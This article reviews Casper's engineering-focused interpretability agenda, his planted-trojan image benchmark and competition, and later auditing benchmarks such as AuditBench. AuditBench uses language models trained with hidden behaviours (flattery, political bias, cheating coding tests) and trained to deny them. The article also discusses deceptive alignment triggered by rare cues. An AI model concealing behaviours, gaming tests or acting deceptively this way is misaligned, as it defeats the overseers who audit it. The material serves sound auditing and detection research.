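# Stephen Casper's agenda for engineering-focused interpretability (EIS XI and EIS XII) and what became of it

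## What the two posts propose, and why

*The Engineer’s Interpretability Sequence* is a series of twelve blog posts, numbered EIS I to EIS XII, about research into how neural networks work internally. Stephen Casper, then a PhD student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), published it in February 2023 on the Alignment Forum and LessWrong, two linked discussion sites for people who work on AI safety. EIS XI, published on 22 February, contains his proposals for future research. EIS XII, published the next day, is a summary of the whole series' argument.

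A neural network gets its behaviour from training, which adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the network gives good answers on examples. Nobody can simply read off from the weights how it reaches an answer. Developers usually check a network on a test set, a collection of examples kept out of training. In the opening post, *The Engineer’s Interpretability Sequence (EIS) I* (2023), Casper pointed out that a test set can miss faults and even encourage them. If the training and test examples share a bias, a biased network scores well.

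Interpretability research offers other ways of checking. Casper prefers to define an interpretability tool broadly, as any method that helps people understand, predict or change what a network does by studying the network or its responses. Mechanistic interpretability is a narrower and more ambitious project in which researchers try to explain a network's behaviour by working out what its internal parts compute. Most of Casper's criticism concerns this work.

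A trojan, or backdoor, is a fault that someone deliberately plants in a network so that a particular trigger causes a wrong output. For instance, someone might add mislabelled pictures to the training data so that the network labels any picture with a certain cartoon smiley face in the corner as a dog. Red teaming means deliberately searching a system for failures. A benchmark is a shared, scored task that researchers use to compare tools, and a baseline is the simpler or standard method that a new tool has to beat.

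### The gap between research and practice

By early 2023 one database listed 5,199 papers on interpretability, and Casper had co-written a survey of more than 300. He complained that most of this work was not very productive, and that engineers working on real AI safety problems hardly used the tools.

He set out the standard behind that judgement in *EIS II*, using a parable based on a real failure. In 2015 users found that a Google image service often labelled black people as gorillas. In the parable Alice, a brilliant mechanistic interpretability researcher, studies the network and writes a paper on the neurons and weights that seem to process human and gorilla faces. Another researcher then edits the network as her theory suggests, and it starts labelling gorillas as humans. Bob, who knows nothing about neural networks, notices that few of the training pictures show black people. He proposes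 adding more and retraining the network, which mostly fixes the problem. Casper argues that nobody should judge Alice's method more generously because it is harder or more interesting, a mistake he calls grading tools on different curves.

One commenter noted that Google's actual remedy, still in place in 2018, was to stop labelling anything as a gorilla. Another defended judging young technologies more leniently, using electric cars as an example. Early electric cars were worse than petrol cars in almost every way, the commenter argued, but people judged them separately, and in some settings still do. Electric cars now impress most people.

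EIS XII lists four faults in the mechanistic work safety researchers had done so far. The researchers cherry-picked examples, studied toy models and toy tasks, relied on human experts to work out explanations by hand, and did not do anything useful with the results. One of Casper's cases shows how the first two faults can mislead. In 2022 Wang and colleagues explained how GPT-2 small, an early language model, picks the right name to finish a sentence in which John and Mary go shopping and John gives something to somebody. In their account, the model collects the names, drops any that occur twice and outputs the one left over. Casper wrote a short story with three people in which this rule gives the wrong name, but GPT-2 small still gave the right one. The explanation may well hold for the sentences Wang and colleagues chose, but it doesn't account for everything the model can do.

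Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, doubted in the comments on EIS I that a lack of useful tools shows a line of research has gone wrong. He argued that a sound plan might need components that nobody has built yet, though he worried that many people were working from a rough intuition and had no such plan. Casper found the argument plausible and asked for a worked-out example. Neel Nanda, a mechanistic interpretability researcher, offered the AI company Anthropic's work on superposition, the way networks pack several concepts into the same neurons. He said researchers had to understand superposition before they could get far with language models. This is a real obstacle, but Nanda did not say when useful tools should appear. Casper was less patient, writing in a comment on EIS V that six years of such work had shown no clear trend towards competitive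 engineering.

### What counts as a good test

Casper sorts the ways of evaluating an interpretability tool into three levels, and the same example applies to all three. Suppose a researcher generates a picture that strongly activates one neuron in an image classifier, and sees something like a dog in it. Calling it a "dog neuron" at this point is evaluation by intuition, which treats a hypothesis as a conclusion. The researcher might then run photographs through the network and find that the neuron responds more to dogs than to other things. Casper calls this kind of evaluation weak and ad hoc. The neuron could be doing something more complicated that only correlates with the presence of dogs, and researchers who devise a new measure for every paper can choose one that makes their method look good.

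Finally, the researcher removes the neuron. The network can no longer recognise dogs, even in pictures unlike its training examples, but does everything else as well as before. The researcher has used the interpretation to change the network in a predictable way. This is the engineering-relevant level, and Casper adds the condition that the tool has to compete with other ways of doing the same job.

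To see how often researchers met that standard, he searched the papers accepted in 2021 by NeurIPS, the largest AI conference, for titles containing "interpretability". He found four and judged that none connected its method to anything of practical value. Four papers are a tiny sample and Casper was the only judge, but he did not hand-pick them.

In Casper's scheme, an interpretability tool can be useful in three ways. People can use it to predict how a network will behave on unfamiliar inputs. For example, someone who concludes that a smiley face makes the network label any picture a "dog" can test this by pasting one onto a photograph of a car. They can also use it to control the network through edits, such as finding and changing the weights behind that trojan so that the trigger stops working and nothing else breaks. Or they can use it to replace the network. If a network that sorts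 numbers into two groups turns out to follow a simple rule, a few lines of code should give the same answers.

### Two premises

EIS XI opens with two points that Casper considered uncontroversial among safety researchers. One is a heading: "Our goal is a toolbox – not a silver bullet." Every tool favours some kinds of explanation over others, so no single tool will suit every problem, and few tools interfere with each other. In his own trojan benchmark, finished shortly before, people got the best overall results when they used all the tools together. But each added tool increases the "alignment tax", the extra resources needed to make a system safe, so he preferred tools that need few resources, run automatically and have already worked on a practical task.

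The other premise is that researchers should judge their work by how much it improves safety relative to capabilities (what AI systems can do). Casper argued that faster progress in capabilities leaves less time for safety research and regulation, and makes it more likely that a few people end up with immense power. He borrowed an example from Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside, who observed in 2022 that networks that do better at their main task also tend to detect anomalous inputs better. A researcher who improves anomaly detection only by building a better network has therefore added no safety beyond what ordinary progress would have brought.

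This premise is in tension with the demand for useful tools, since a tool that helps engineers can also help them build stronger systems. In a comment on EIS I, Charlie Steiner asked how Casper would handle such dual uses, particularly in basic research. Casper replied that the concern applies to alignment work in general, and that interpretability tools are probably less risky than, for example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers. He added that a tool can be relevant to engineers without setting records on anything dangerous, and that he mostly had fairly simple debugging in mind. This reply fits modest tools better than the powerful ones his programme would produce if it succeeded. In EIS XI, he also didn't offer a way to measure safety against capabilities, and referred readers to Hendrycks and Woodside for the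 full discussion.

### The six directions of EIS XI

Casper first proposed benchmarks, because he thought rigorous tests of whether tools help with practical tasks might be among the field's most important and neglected needs. Researchers had made a start on all three forms of useful task, but only one paper he cited, by Lindner and colleagues, dealt with language. He also wanted to automate the scoring. In the trojan benchmark, people had judged how helpful each tool was, which took time and money. Casper and his co-authors also gave the same multiple-choice tests to CLIP, a model that matches images with text, but it did poorly compared with people. He planned to start similar work on language models "very soon".

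Casper considers a real-world test even better than a good benchmark, so he next proposes red teaming "in the wild". His model was a 2022 study in which Rando and colleagues probed the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion. In a May 2023 interview with Daniel Filan for the podcast AXRP, Casper said he hoped to see papers in which researchers choose a deployed system, find problems with it, tell its makers and publish the case. He thought such cases could also help make way for compulsory audits, similar to the clinical trials that American regulators require for drugs. In EIS XI, he wrote only that he "may" take up this work himself soon.

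Casper also accepted exploratory work that develops concepts rather than tools, provided it does not dominate the field. For such work, he recommended looking at the overlap between interpretability and adversarial attacks (inputs designed to fool a network), continual learning, modularity, compression and the study of biological brains. Methods from those fields might yield new tools, and the overlap might attract people from different backgrounds.

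Casper thought that combining existing tools was perhaps the most compelling kind of work. He distinguished intrinsic methods, which people apply before or during training to make a network easier to understand, from post hoc methods, which they use to study the finished network. Almost any intrinsic method can be combined with almost any post hoc one, yet hardly anybody had tried this. He pointed to image recognition, where rapid progress in the 2010s came from using many techniques at once, and to a 2017 paper in which Hessel and colleagues combined known techniques to get much better results in reinforcement learning. He thought such combinations offered easy progress and recommended the work to newcomers.

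Filan objected that networks may perform so well precisely because training is free to find its own structure, so imposing an interpretable structure would make them worse. Casper agreed that most intrinsic methods reduce performance somewhat, but he expected some combinations of methods to reduce it much less than others. He conceded that the approach might not produce competitive networks at all, but almost no one had investigated whether it could.

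The fifth proposal concerns mechanistic interpretability. Explaining a network mechanistically requires forming a hypothesis about what it computes and then testing it. Casper thought researchers were making progress on testing, thanks to methods such as causal scrubbing, which measures how well a hypothesis accounts for what happens inside the network. Forming the hypothesis is the hard part, because it amounts to writing a program that does what the network does. People can do this by hand on toy problems, which Casper thought had hidden the difficulty. EIS XI therefore calls for automating the translation of networks into programs, perhaps by first training networks to be more interpretable or by distilling them into simpler models.

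Filan wondered whether this was as hard as writing a program from scratch, since the researcher has all the weights and so knows, in a sense, exactly how the network works. Casper agreed that access to the weights helps in practice, but knew of no theoretical result showing that it removes the difficulty. *EIS V* compares the problem to translating between Python and Java, which engineers can only partly automate even though people can read both languages.

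The last proposal is latent adversarial training, in which developers train a network to behave well while they disturb its internal activations instead of its inputs. Casper wanted to use it against deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well throughout testing but misbehaves once some cue appears. If the cue were the factors of RSA-2048, a number so large that nobody had factored it, no tester could produce the input that triggers the bad behaviour. Others had used the method to make image classifiers more robust and to help language models generalise, but he knew of no attempt to use it on a problem resembling deception. He suggested a small experiment in which developers would choose phrases that are normal English but don't occur in a language model's training text, then train the model never to produce them, even under the worst internal disturbance. The model would have learned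 to say these phrases without ever having seen them, much as a deceptive model could acquire a behaviour that never showed up in training. Casper said he would work on this soon, and he later published a paper on the method, *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*.

Casper had two firm plans, for language-model benchmarks and latent adversarial training, and a possible third for red teaming. He announced no specific project of his own for exploratory work, combinations of tools, or translation into programs.

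### The charge of isolation

In *EIS V*, Casper argued for closer ties with academic research, saying that safety researchers had cut themselves off from the wider field and were renaming or redoing its work. EIS XII briefly repeats the argument. Closer ties are not among the six proposals, and EIS XI touches on them only through its call for work across neighbouring fields.

Casper's longest example concerns neurons that respond to several unrelated things. Academic researchers had called this "entanglement" since at least 2012 and had developed many disentanglement methods to reduce it. Safety researchers took up much the same problem from 2017 and came to use the terms "polysemanticity" and "superposition". Casper made a similar complaint about probing, in which researchers train a small classifier on a network's activations to learn what information they contain. He thought "contrast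 consistent search", a 2022 method for detecting when a model says something false, was a form of probing under a new name. He also believed safety researchers had not noticed that they were attempting program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs, which already had its own textbooks and a long record of difficulty.

Several readers of *EIS V* welcomed the post, and one saw the same habit in other areas of alignment research. A critic answered that reinventing and reframing ideas can be valuable. Casper agreed that some reframing is productive but didn't think this example was. He said that the double vocabulary had confused him, and that disentanglement research had produced useful intrinsic methods while the safety community had not. Filan pressed him on what safety researchers were missing. Casper brought up an Anthropic paper on reducing entanglement by making neurons compete with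 one another, an idea with a long history elsewhere. Filan replied that the paper uses the established term, lateral inhibition. Casper then conceded that Anthropic's researchers probably knew the earlier work, and redirected his complaint to what the rest of the community reads and talks about.

So the duplicate vocabulary is well documented, but there is much less evidence that it did harm. Casper offered one more piece of evidence in EIS XI, a reading list of past work that he thought had competitively done something engineers would want. He told Filan that it had 21 or 22 papers, mostly by people outside the safety community's interpretability circle. He also called the list subjective and incomplete, so it is better evidence that useful work existed elsewhere than of how much safety researchers lost by not reading it.

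## The tests Casper organised: planted trojans and hidden labelling rules

Casper was already applying his own standard when he wrote EIS XI. He and six colleagues had built a benchmark from planted trojans, and in EIS VII he had set readers two puzzles about small networks trained on secret labelling rules.

Most tests of interpretability tools have no known right answers to compare the results against. If a tool suggests that a classifier reacts to forks, a researcher usually can't look up whether it does. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted faults in a network themselves. Because they knew which feature triggered each fault, they could count how often a tool led people to it.

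### Twelve planted faults

Casper and his colleagues started with a ResNet50, a standard image classifier that sorts photographs into the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet collection. They altered a small share of the training data and trained the network for two more passes through the data. The resulting network had 12 trojans, plus four more that they kept secret for a later competition.

A patch triggers four of the 12 trojans. The researchers pasted a small image, such as a green star or a smiley emoji, into one in every 3,000 training pictures and changed the label. A style triggers four more. For these, the researchers redrew whole pictures in a texture such as jellybeans or wood grain. For the last four, they changed only the labels of photographs that already contained a certain object.

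The fork trojan is one of the natural trojans. The researchers used an object detector to find training photographs with forks in them and relabelled some of these, about one in every 1,500 training pictures, as "cicada". The trojan worked on 30.8% of unseen photographs containing a fork. The patch trojans worked more than 90% of the time, but Casper and his co-authors thought the natural ones might be the most realistic, because any network trained on ImageNet learns to connect forks with food in much the same way.

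Half of the patch and style trojans work only on images from one category. For instance, a patch showing a strawberry makes the network label a red wolf as a goose, but should not change how it labels other pictures. The researchers included these trojans because real failures often come from an unfamiliar combination of features.

### Highlighting the trigger

Feature attribution tools mark the parts of a picture that most affected the output, so they can't find a trigger that isn't in the user's pictures. The researchers therefore made the test easier by supplying pictures that already contained the patch. They ran 16 tools on 100 such pictures and measured how closely each tool's highlighting matched the patch's true position.

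The baseline was an edge detector, which marks outlines in a picture and uses no information about the network. Only occlusion, which covers part of a picture and records how the network's output changes, consistently beat it. Five other tools did modestly better on average. This is a poor result for a popular family of tools, especially since the task assumes the user has already found the faulty pictures.

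### Building pictures of the trigger

Feature synthesis tools don't need such pictures. Given the network and the label "cicada", they generate an image meant to produce that label, ideally one that looks like a fork. Casper and colleagues tested seven existing tools and two new ones, and kept the ten most effective of each tool's 100 images.

Four of the seven were versions of feature visualisation, which builds an image that strongly activates a chosen neuron. TABOR was designed to reconstruct trojan triggers. The adversarial patch method adjusts the pixels of a patch until the network assigns the target label to pictures containing it. Casper's earlier method, called RFLA-Perturb, adjusts the internal activations of an image generator instead of the pixels, and so tends to produce more recognisable features. The first new tool, RFLA-Gen, retrains the generator to produce many patches.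 The second, SNAFUE, takes the patches from RFLA-Perturb and searches a large collection of natural images for ones the network represents similarly.

The researchers then surveyed 1,000 people in ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw the images from one tool, and the tenth saw the images from all nine. For every trojan, people picked the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the four trojans of each type, and leaves out the three weaker versions of feature visualisation.

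| Tool | Patches | Styles | Natural objects | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR | 20 | 27 | 9 | 18 |
| Feature visualisation (best version) | 62 | 6 | 45 | 37 |
| Adversarial patch | 48 | 18 | 25 | 30 |
| RFLA-Perturb | 51 | 12 | 80 | 47 |
| RFLA-Gen | 42 | 13 | 71 | 42 |
| SNAFUE | 29 | 10 | 77 | 39 |
| All nine tools together | 58 | 8 | 81 | 49 |

No tool got people to 50% accuracy overall, and none worked reliably on style trojans. People who saw the images from all nine tools did worse than chance on the style trojans, so the images seem to have misled them.

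Results also varied a great deal between similar tools. With RFLA-Perturb, 98 people out of 100 recognised the fork, but only one did with the closely related RFLA-Gen. The strawberry patch was recognised by 69 people with RFLA-Gen and 10 with RFLA-Perturb.

Visualising neurons inside the network helped people less than visualising the output neuron for the target label (24% against 37% for the better pair of versions). The researchers thought this was probably because networks recognise a feature through several neurons at once, and because many of the neurons they visualised had little to do with the trigger. This is a single experiment with one way of choosing neurons, but it bears on Casper's criticism of mechanistic work because it gives a reason for caution about judging a network's overall behaviour from a few of its parts.

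The researchers also tried CLIP as a substitute for human judges. Its average confidence in the right answer ranged from 6% to 21%, depending on the tool, and was lowest for the three tools that helped people most. A developer who used CLIP to choose between tools would have picked the wrong ones.

### Do several tools beat one?

The benchmark is weak evidence for the claim in EIS XI that a toolbox works better than any single tool. All nine tools together scored 49% and RFLA-Perturb alone scored 47%, a difference that the published paper reports is not statistically significant. The later competition report repeats the claim that combinations tend to do better but omits this qualification.

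The scores for individual trojans give some support to the idea that the tools complement one another. For each of the eight patch and natural trojans, at least one tool helped 69 or more people out of 100. Using the best tool for each of the 12 trojans would have given an average of about 72%, but nobody could have known in advance which tool that was. Showing people the images from all the tools together didn't reach that average or beat the best single tool on any trojan, though it did prevent some complete failures, such as RFLA-Gen's on the fork. The benchmark therefore doesn't show how to take advantage of the tools' complementary strengths.

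### Planted faults and natural ones

Casper and colleagues acknowledged several limits of the test. It has only 12 trojans of three types, and the results may depend on the details of a multiple-choice survey. Someone investigating a real network would not have eight options to choose from. Training also tends to create an unusually strong link between a trojan's trigger and its output, so real faults may be much harder to find than planted ones. But they were also unsure how much a bad score should count against a tool.

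They also used SNAFUE to look for faults that nobody had planted, searching for natural images that would fool an ordinary classifier when pasted into other pictures. Pasting in a cat could make the network mistake a photocopier for a printer, and pasting in young children could make it mistake a tandem bicycle for a tricycle. SNAFUE found images that worked, without human help, for all nine attacks of this kind that they knew of from earlier research.

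These successes mostly involved categories that are already easy to confuse. The researchers also tried a case closer to a safety problem, in which a vision system mistakes a person for a vehicle or a traffic sign. They used ten categories of clothing to stand in for pedestrians and ten categories related to traffic. Of the 1,000 natural images that SNAFUE selected, only one fooled the network on at least half of the test pictures. The tool may be weak, or the network may have few such faults. The researchers had no way to tell which without planting faults for the tool to find.

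### The 2024 competition

Casper turned the benchmark into a competition for SaTML 2024, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. The competition ran for six months, until 22 March 2024. According to the rules on MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* page, a team could win $4,000 by beating the 49% record with a new method. The competition also offered $1,000 for each of the four secret trojans, split between everyone who identified it.

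*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that Jieun Yun's team set a new record with RFLA-Gen2, a modified version of RFLA-Gen.

The secret trojans were harder in one respect, because entrants had no options to choose from. They did know which wrong label each trojan produced. A spoon triggered the label "lawn mower", a carrot triggered "drum", a chair triggered "coho salmon" and a potted plant triggered "punching bag". Two of the five entries, from Yun's team and Angus Nicolson, identified all four triggers. Two others identified three, and the last, which used SNAFUE, identified only the spoon.

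Some of the wrong guesses suggest why the task is difficult. The SNAFUE entry proposed boxing gloves for the punching bag and a barrel for the drum. Gloves are used with punching bags and barrels look like drums, so the tool may have found associations the network had correctly learned about those categories. Arush Tagade and Jessica Rumbelow, who found three of the four trojans, had the same problem with their own method. When they searched only for the image that most strongly produced a label, ordinary features tended to hide the trojan.

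For his method, TextCAVs, Nicolson trained a simple conversion from CLIP's representations to the classifier's internal activations, which turns any word, such as "carrot", into a direction inside the classifier. He could then calculate how much a small push in that direction would raise the score for "drum". He ran a list of candidate words from a language model through both the trojaned network and a clean one, and ranked the words by how much more sensitive the trojaned network was to them. This removes the words that any classifier would connect with drums.

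RFLA-Gen2 trains an image generator to produce patches that make the trojaned network give the target label, and penalises patches that look like the target itself. Yun's team also compared the trojaned network's predictions with a clean network's, which helped them choose patches that reflected the planted fault.

Both winning entries therefore relied on a clean network. An investigator might have one if somebody had tampered with a public model, or if the fault appeared when a developer retrained an older version. No clean copy exists if the network picked up its fault in its original training. However, the two entries that found three trojans did not use a clean network in their published methods, so comparing against one may have helped find only one more of the four trojans.

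One of those two, by Hayden Moore and colleagues, combined image synthesis with written captions. Carnegie Mellon University's *SaTML CNN Interpretability Competition Submission* (2024) gives their caption for the fork trojan as "there is a fork that is sitting on a plate with a fork". The caption for the apple describes someone holding a blue and green object.

From the benchmark and competition, Casper and colleagues concluded that several methods could help people find all the patch and natural-object trojans, but that style trojans remained hard to find. They suggested that the tools might be unable to show styles clearly, or that survey participants might be unable to recognise them. *Who's the Evil Twin?* (2025) later also found attack-based methods effective on image networks. In its auditing games, these methods gave correct predictions every time, though with the help of hints.

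### Recovering a hidden rule

The puzzles in EIS VII concern the most demanding use of interpretability, which is replacing a network with a simple program. For each puzzle, Casper invented a labelling rule, trained a small network on the labels and published the network without the rule. He wanted to see how mechanistic interpretability researchers would do on problems they had not picked themselves.

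The first network sorts pictures of handwritten digits into two groups. Casper's rule labelled each picture by its pixel-by-pixel distance from one particular picture of a 1. Pictures that were very close or very far got the label 1, and those in between got 0.

Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn worked this out at a hackathon and described it in *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* (2023). They plotted the activity of a layer of 200 neurons along the two directions in which it varied most. The points formed a V, with the pictures labelled 0 at the corner and those labelled 1 along the arms. They then generated an image for each neuron. Many of these images showed a 1, or a 1 with light and dark reversed.

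They found that the picture of the 1, which Casper had published as a hint, lay at the far end of one arm. The digit at the end of the other arm was a 0, which didn't help. Eventually they tried the negative of the hint, and it fitted. After more trial and error, they found a formula that agreed with 96.2% of the network's labels. As a final check, they swapped the neurons' activations between pictures that their explanation treated as equivalent. If the explanation was right, the labels should have stayed the same, and 93–94% of them did.

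Interpreting a network that only sorts digits into two groups took a lot of skilled work. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn, who called themselves "somewhat experienced", needed about 24 working hours for each puzzle, and Heimersheim then spent a couple more days on tests and writing up.

In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* (June 2023), Casper called the first solution a clear win for mechanistic interpretability. He also regretted giving the hint, because it had let someone else find the rule by playing with the model, without any mechanistic analysis. He was confident that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn would have succeeded without it. But the win is less clear by the standard of his own gorilla parable, since a simpler method recovered the rule with the same hint. The mechanistic solution did explain how the neurons produced the answer, which the rule alone does not.

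### A network that had not learned the program

The second puzzle used a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, with a single layer. It reads two whole numbers from 0 to 112, *x* and *y*, and answers 0 or 1. Casper's program keeps a score that starts at zero:

- It adds 3 if *x*² < 200√*y*.
- It subtracts 2 if *y*² < 600√*x*.
- It rounds *x*^1.5 down to a whole number, divides by 8, takes the remainder, subtracts 5 and adds the result to the score.
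- If the score is now below −3 and *y* < 133 − *x*, it adds 5.5.

The label is 0 if the final score is negative and 1 otherwise.

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn found no trace of these steps in the network. If each pair of numbers is plotted as a point on a grid, the program's answers form shapes, which they thought the network had more or less memorised. Each input number pushes the network's activations along two directions, and the answer is 1 only if both totals pass a threshold. When they swapped activations in ways that shouldn't matter if this explanation was right, 94% of the network's answers stayed the same. They argued that nobody could realistically recover Casper's program from the weights, because the network had never learned it. They didn't consider this a failure, since they had set out to understand the network and had mostly done so.

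Casper declared the puzzle solved, "just with an asterisk". He thought the solution was thorough enough to win without the program, though he could have insisted on it. The solution didn't explain why the network made its mistakes near the curved boundaries between regions.

The result led Casper to expect very limited progress from attempts to explain realistic models thoroughly. He thought that work on hand-picked examples had encouraged a belief that neural networks contain neat programs. If they mostly fill in the gaps between memorised examples, researchers who look for programs are looking for the wrong thing, and even a good explanation of a network may teach people little about its subject. One tiny network is limited evidence for such a broad conclusion, though he also pointed to theoretical work and to the field's general difficulties. The result also poses a problem for his own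 proposal in EIS XI to automate the translation of networks into programs, because a faithful translation of this network would look nothing like the program that produced its labels.

Another researcher disputed the account of the one-layer transformer after a second careful analysis. *Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)* presents evidence that the network does use a coherent method. For each value of *x*, the correct answers follow one of six simple patterns as *y* increases, such as all 1s, or 0s and then 1s. In this explanation, the network builds the patterns from a few basic pieces. Four carefully chosen neurons out of its 1,024 were enough to match 98.7% of its answers. However, the researcher already knew Casper's program and had not tested the explanation independently.

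Casper concluded that future challenges should not use toy problems. A commenter objected that such problems are accessible, require few resources, and let researchers try out immature methods before committing more to them. Casper repeated his earlier criticism of toy work in reply.

People were still solving similar puzzles by hand in 2026. Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles* is a monthly series in which solvers work out what algorithm a small network has learned. *Can you reverse engineer our neural network?* describes a solver spending hours merging redundant neurons and comparing lists of weights in a puzzle set by the trading firm Jane Street. Some of those simplifications follow fixed rules that a computer could apply. But these puzzles are meant for people, so they do not settle whether automated program recovery has advanced since 2023.

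## Finding and removing hidden behaviours in language models

In EIS XI, Casper asked for benchmarks on language models and for a way to score them without paying human judges. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) supplied both. It built on "auditing games", in which people investigate a model that somebody has deliberately given a hidden aim or behaviour, and did not cite Casper's image benchmark.

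In a 2025 game, three of four human teams discovered that a model had learned to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers. But suitable people are scarce, and a team can't play again once it knows the answer. Bricken, Wang and colleagues therefore gave the same challenge to an AI agent in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025). In one example, interpretability tools led the agent to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, and the agent confirmed this by testing the model. *AuditBench* extends this approach from one model to 56.

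### Fifty-six models and an AI investigator

All 56 models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open-weight language model. Each plays a fictional assistant called PRISM-4 and has one of 14 planted behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in almost any conversation, while others appear only in certain circumstances. For example, one model favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only praise to researchers from Anthropic but treats everyone else normally.

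The researchers taught each behaviour in two ways. Some models learned from 3,000 conversations that showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learned from 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which PRISM-4 had behaved that way. Many of the models admitted the behaviour when asked, which would have made the test too easy, so the researchers also trained them not to. The milder of two methods gave the models examples of unrevealing answers, and the stronger one also penalised admissions. This produced 56 models, one for each combination of the 14 behaviours, two ways of teaching them and two ways of discouraging admissions.

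The investigator is Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It questions the target model at length and then makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Another model, given the right answer, checks whether any guess matches it. Haiku investigates each target model 16 times with each set of tools, for a total of nearly 900 investigations per set. Ordinary chat is the baseline, and the researchers add one tool at a time. The task is more open than Casper's image survey, where people chose from eight options.

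### Black-box tools did best

With ordinary chat alone, the investigator found the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. The three best tools were all black-box, meaning that they use only the model's inputs and outputs:

- Text completion (58.0%) has the model continue a piece of raw text outside the chat format.
- User sampling (53.2%) has it write what a user might say.
- Prefilling (51.6%) supplies the first words of its answer.

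In each case a helper model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts, ran them and returned the results. When Haiku wrote its own prompts, the same three techniques did no better than chat. The improvement therefore depended on both the techniques and the automated search.

The researchers also tried five white-box tools, which read or change the model's activations. One uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features drawn from a large collection. People or other models can label many of these features from the text that activates them. The tool gave the investigator labels for the features that were active while the target model answered 50 standard questions, after filtering out features that looked like noise. Another, an activation oracle, is a language model trained to describe activations in words.

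The white-box tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the milder training against admissions. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations and had the same milder training. On models with the stronger training, they lowered success by 3.5 percentage points for those that had learned from documents and 3.8 for those that had learned from conversations.

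Text completion, a black-box tool, found the behaviour more than 80% of the time in models that had learned it from documents, regardless of how they had been trained not to admit it. This may be because the tool resembles the way those models learned. But in the hardest group, which had learned the behaviour from conversations and had the stronger training against admitting it, no black-box or white-box tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

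The results for one model show why the choice of baseline matters. The model expresses scepticism about attempts to regulate AI, but only when the conversation turns to specific legislation. With chat alone, Haiku found this behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts. SAE features about AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy, and it then succeeded in 8. That was a clear improvement on chat alone, but Haiku succeeded in 14 attempts with activation oracles and in 15 each with prefilling and text completion, so by Casper's standard the SAE was not competitive. This model was also one of the 12 on which the researchers had tuned their tools, so the results may overstate how well the tools work.

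The results for interpretability tools disappointed some readers. The researchers had trained the models to resist questioning, which should have put black-box tools at a disadvantage. One commenter on the *AuditBench* announcement on LessWrong was surprised that white-box tools still mostly failed to beat them, and called this a meaningful negative result for using white-box tools in auditing. Another replied that it counts mainly against current methods, because much better white-box tools may exist that nobody has tried. The second commenter also accepted that the failures so far were a reason to expect less from the next attempts.

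### Why true evidence did not always help

To tune their tools efficiently, Sheshadri and colleagues used a proxy task in which a model judged whether a tool's output pointed towards the hidden behaviour. Tools that did well on this task often failed to improve the investigations, for three main reasons.

Haiku often didn't use the tools it had. In two thirds of the attempts where plain text completion was available, it never tried it. When it could write the start of the model's answer, it often chose words the model would probably have said anyway.

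Other tools misled Haiku. One tool pushes the model's activations towards honesty, but the altered models' answers often described faults the models didn't have. Haiku spent its time investigating these false leads, and its overall success rate fell to 22.3%, well below the rate with chat alone.

Even accurate clues can be hard to interpret. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. The SAE features concerned the format of competitive programming problems, which was the right area, but Haiku asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. The judge in the proxy task already knew the answer, which makes a clue much easier to recognise.

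A more capable investigator might overcome some of these problems, and the researchers expected good help with prompting to matter less as agents improve. They also noted that their main results come from a single base model, in which they planted each behaviour by narrow fine-tuning (further training on one behaviour). Such training changes a small, recognisable part of a model's activations, so these behaviours may be easier to find than ones that develop over the whole of training.

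The benchmark also had faulty training data. In the models with the stronger training, about 11% of the training pairs contained a user's message where the assistant's answer should have been, so some of these models invented replies from the user. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated all the experiments. The baseline was about 37% before the correction. Black-box tools still came out ahead after it.

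### Later tests

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) report the best later result on *AuditBench* for a tool that changes the model itself, in *Introspection Adapters*. They planted known behaviours in nearly 600 versions of one base model, then trained a single small set of extra weights, the adapter, that makes any of these versions describe its own behaviour. When they attached the adapter to the *AuditBench* models, which were not used to train it, the investigator succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next best tool in their comparison and 44% for the best existing white-box tool. Their figures for the older tools don't match the corrected benchmark, where text completion reached 58.0%, so the adapter's lead is uncertain.

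The method is also limited in practice because it works best on behaviours added after the base model was finished. In two test cases, models reported a behaviour in 22% and 26% of their answers when it was added afterwards, but in only 8% and 10% when the base model already had it. The winners of Casper's image competition were similarly limited, since they needed a clean network for comparison.

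Other researchers found the adapters unreliable. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026), success ranged from near-perfect to zero, depending on the behaviour and how the model had learned it. The paper proposes training a separate adapter for each model from that model's own training data, which roughly halved the rate of false reports. This suits a developer checking its own model, but an outsider would rarely have the data. In *WaXup*, Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026) found that an adapter quickly memorises the models it trains on. They made those models more varied by averaging the weights of pairs of them, which raised the rate of correct self-reports on *AuditBench* models by 4.7 points.

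*AuditBench* hardly measures false reports, because every model in it has a planted behaviour and the investigator is not penalised for making nine wrong guesses. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an AI auditor read answers from an ordinary Llama model with nothing planted in it. When the instructions forbade the model to deny having goals, the auditor correctly reported no hidden behaviour only 8% of the time. With two other sets of instructions it was right about half the time, so a developer who audited ordinary models this way would get many false alarms.

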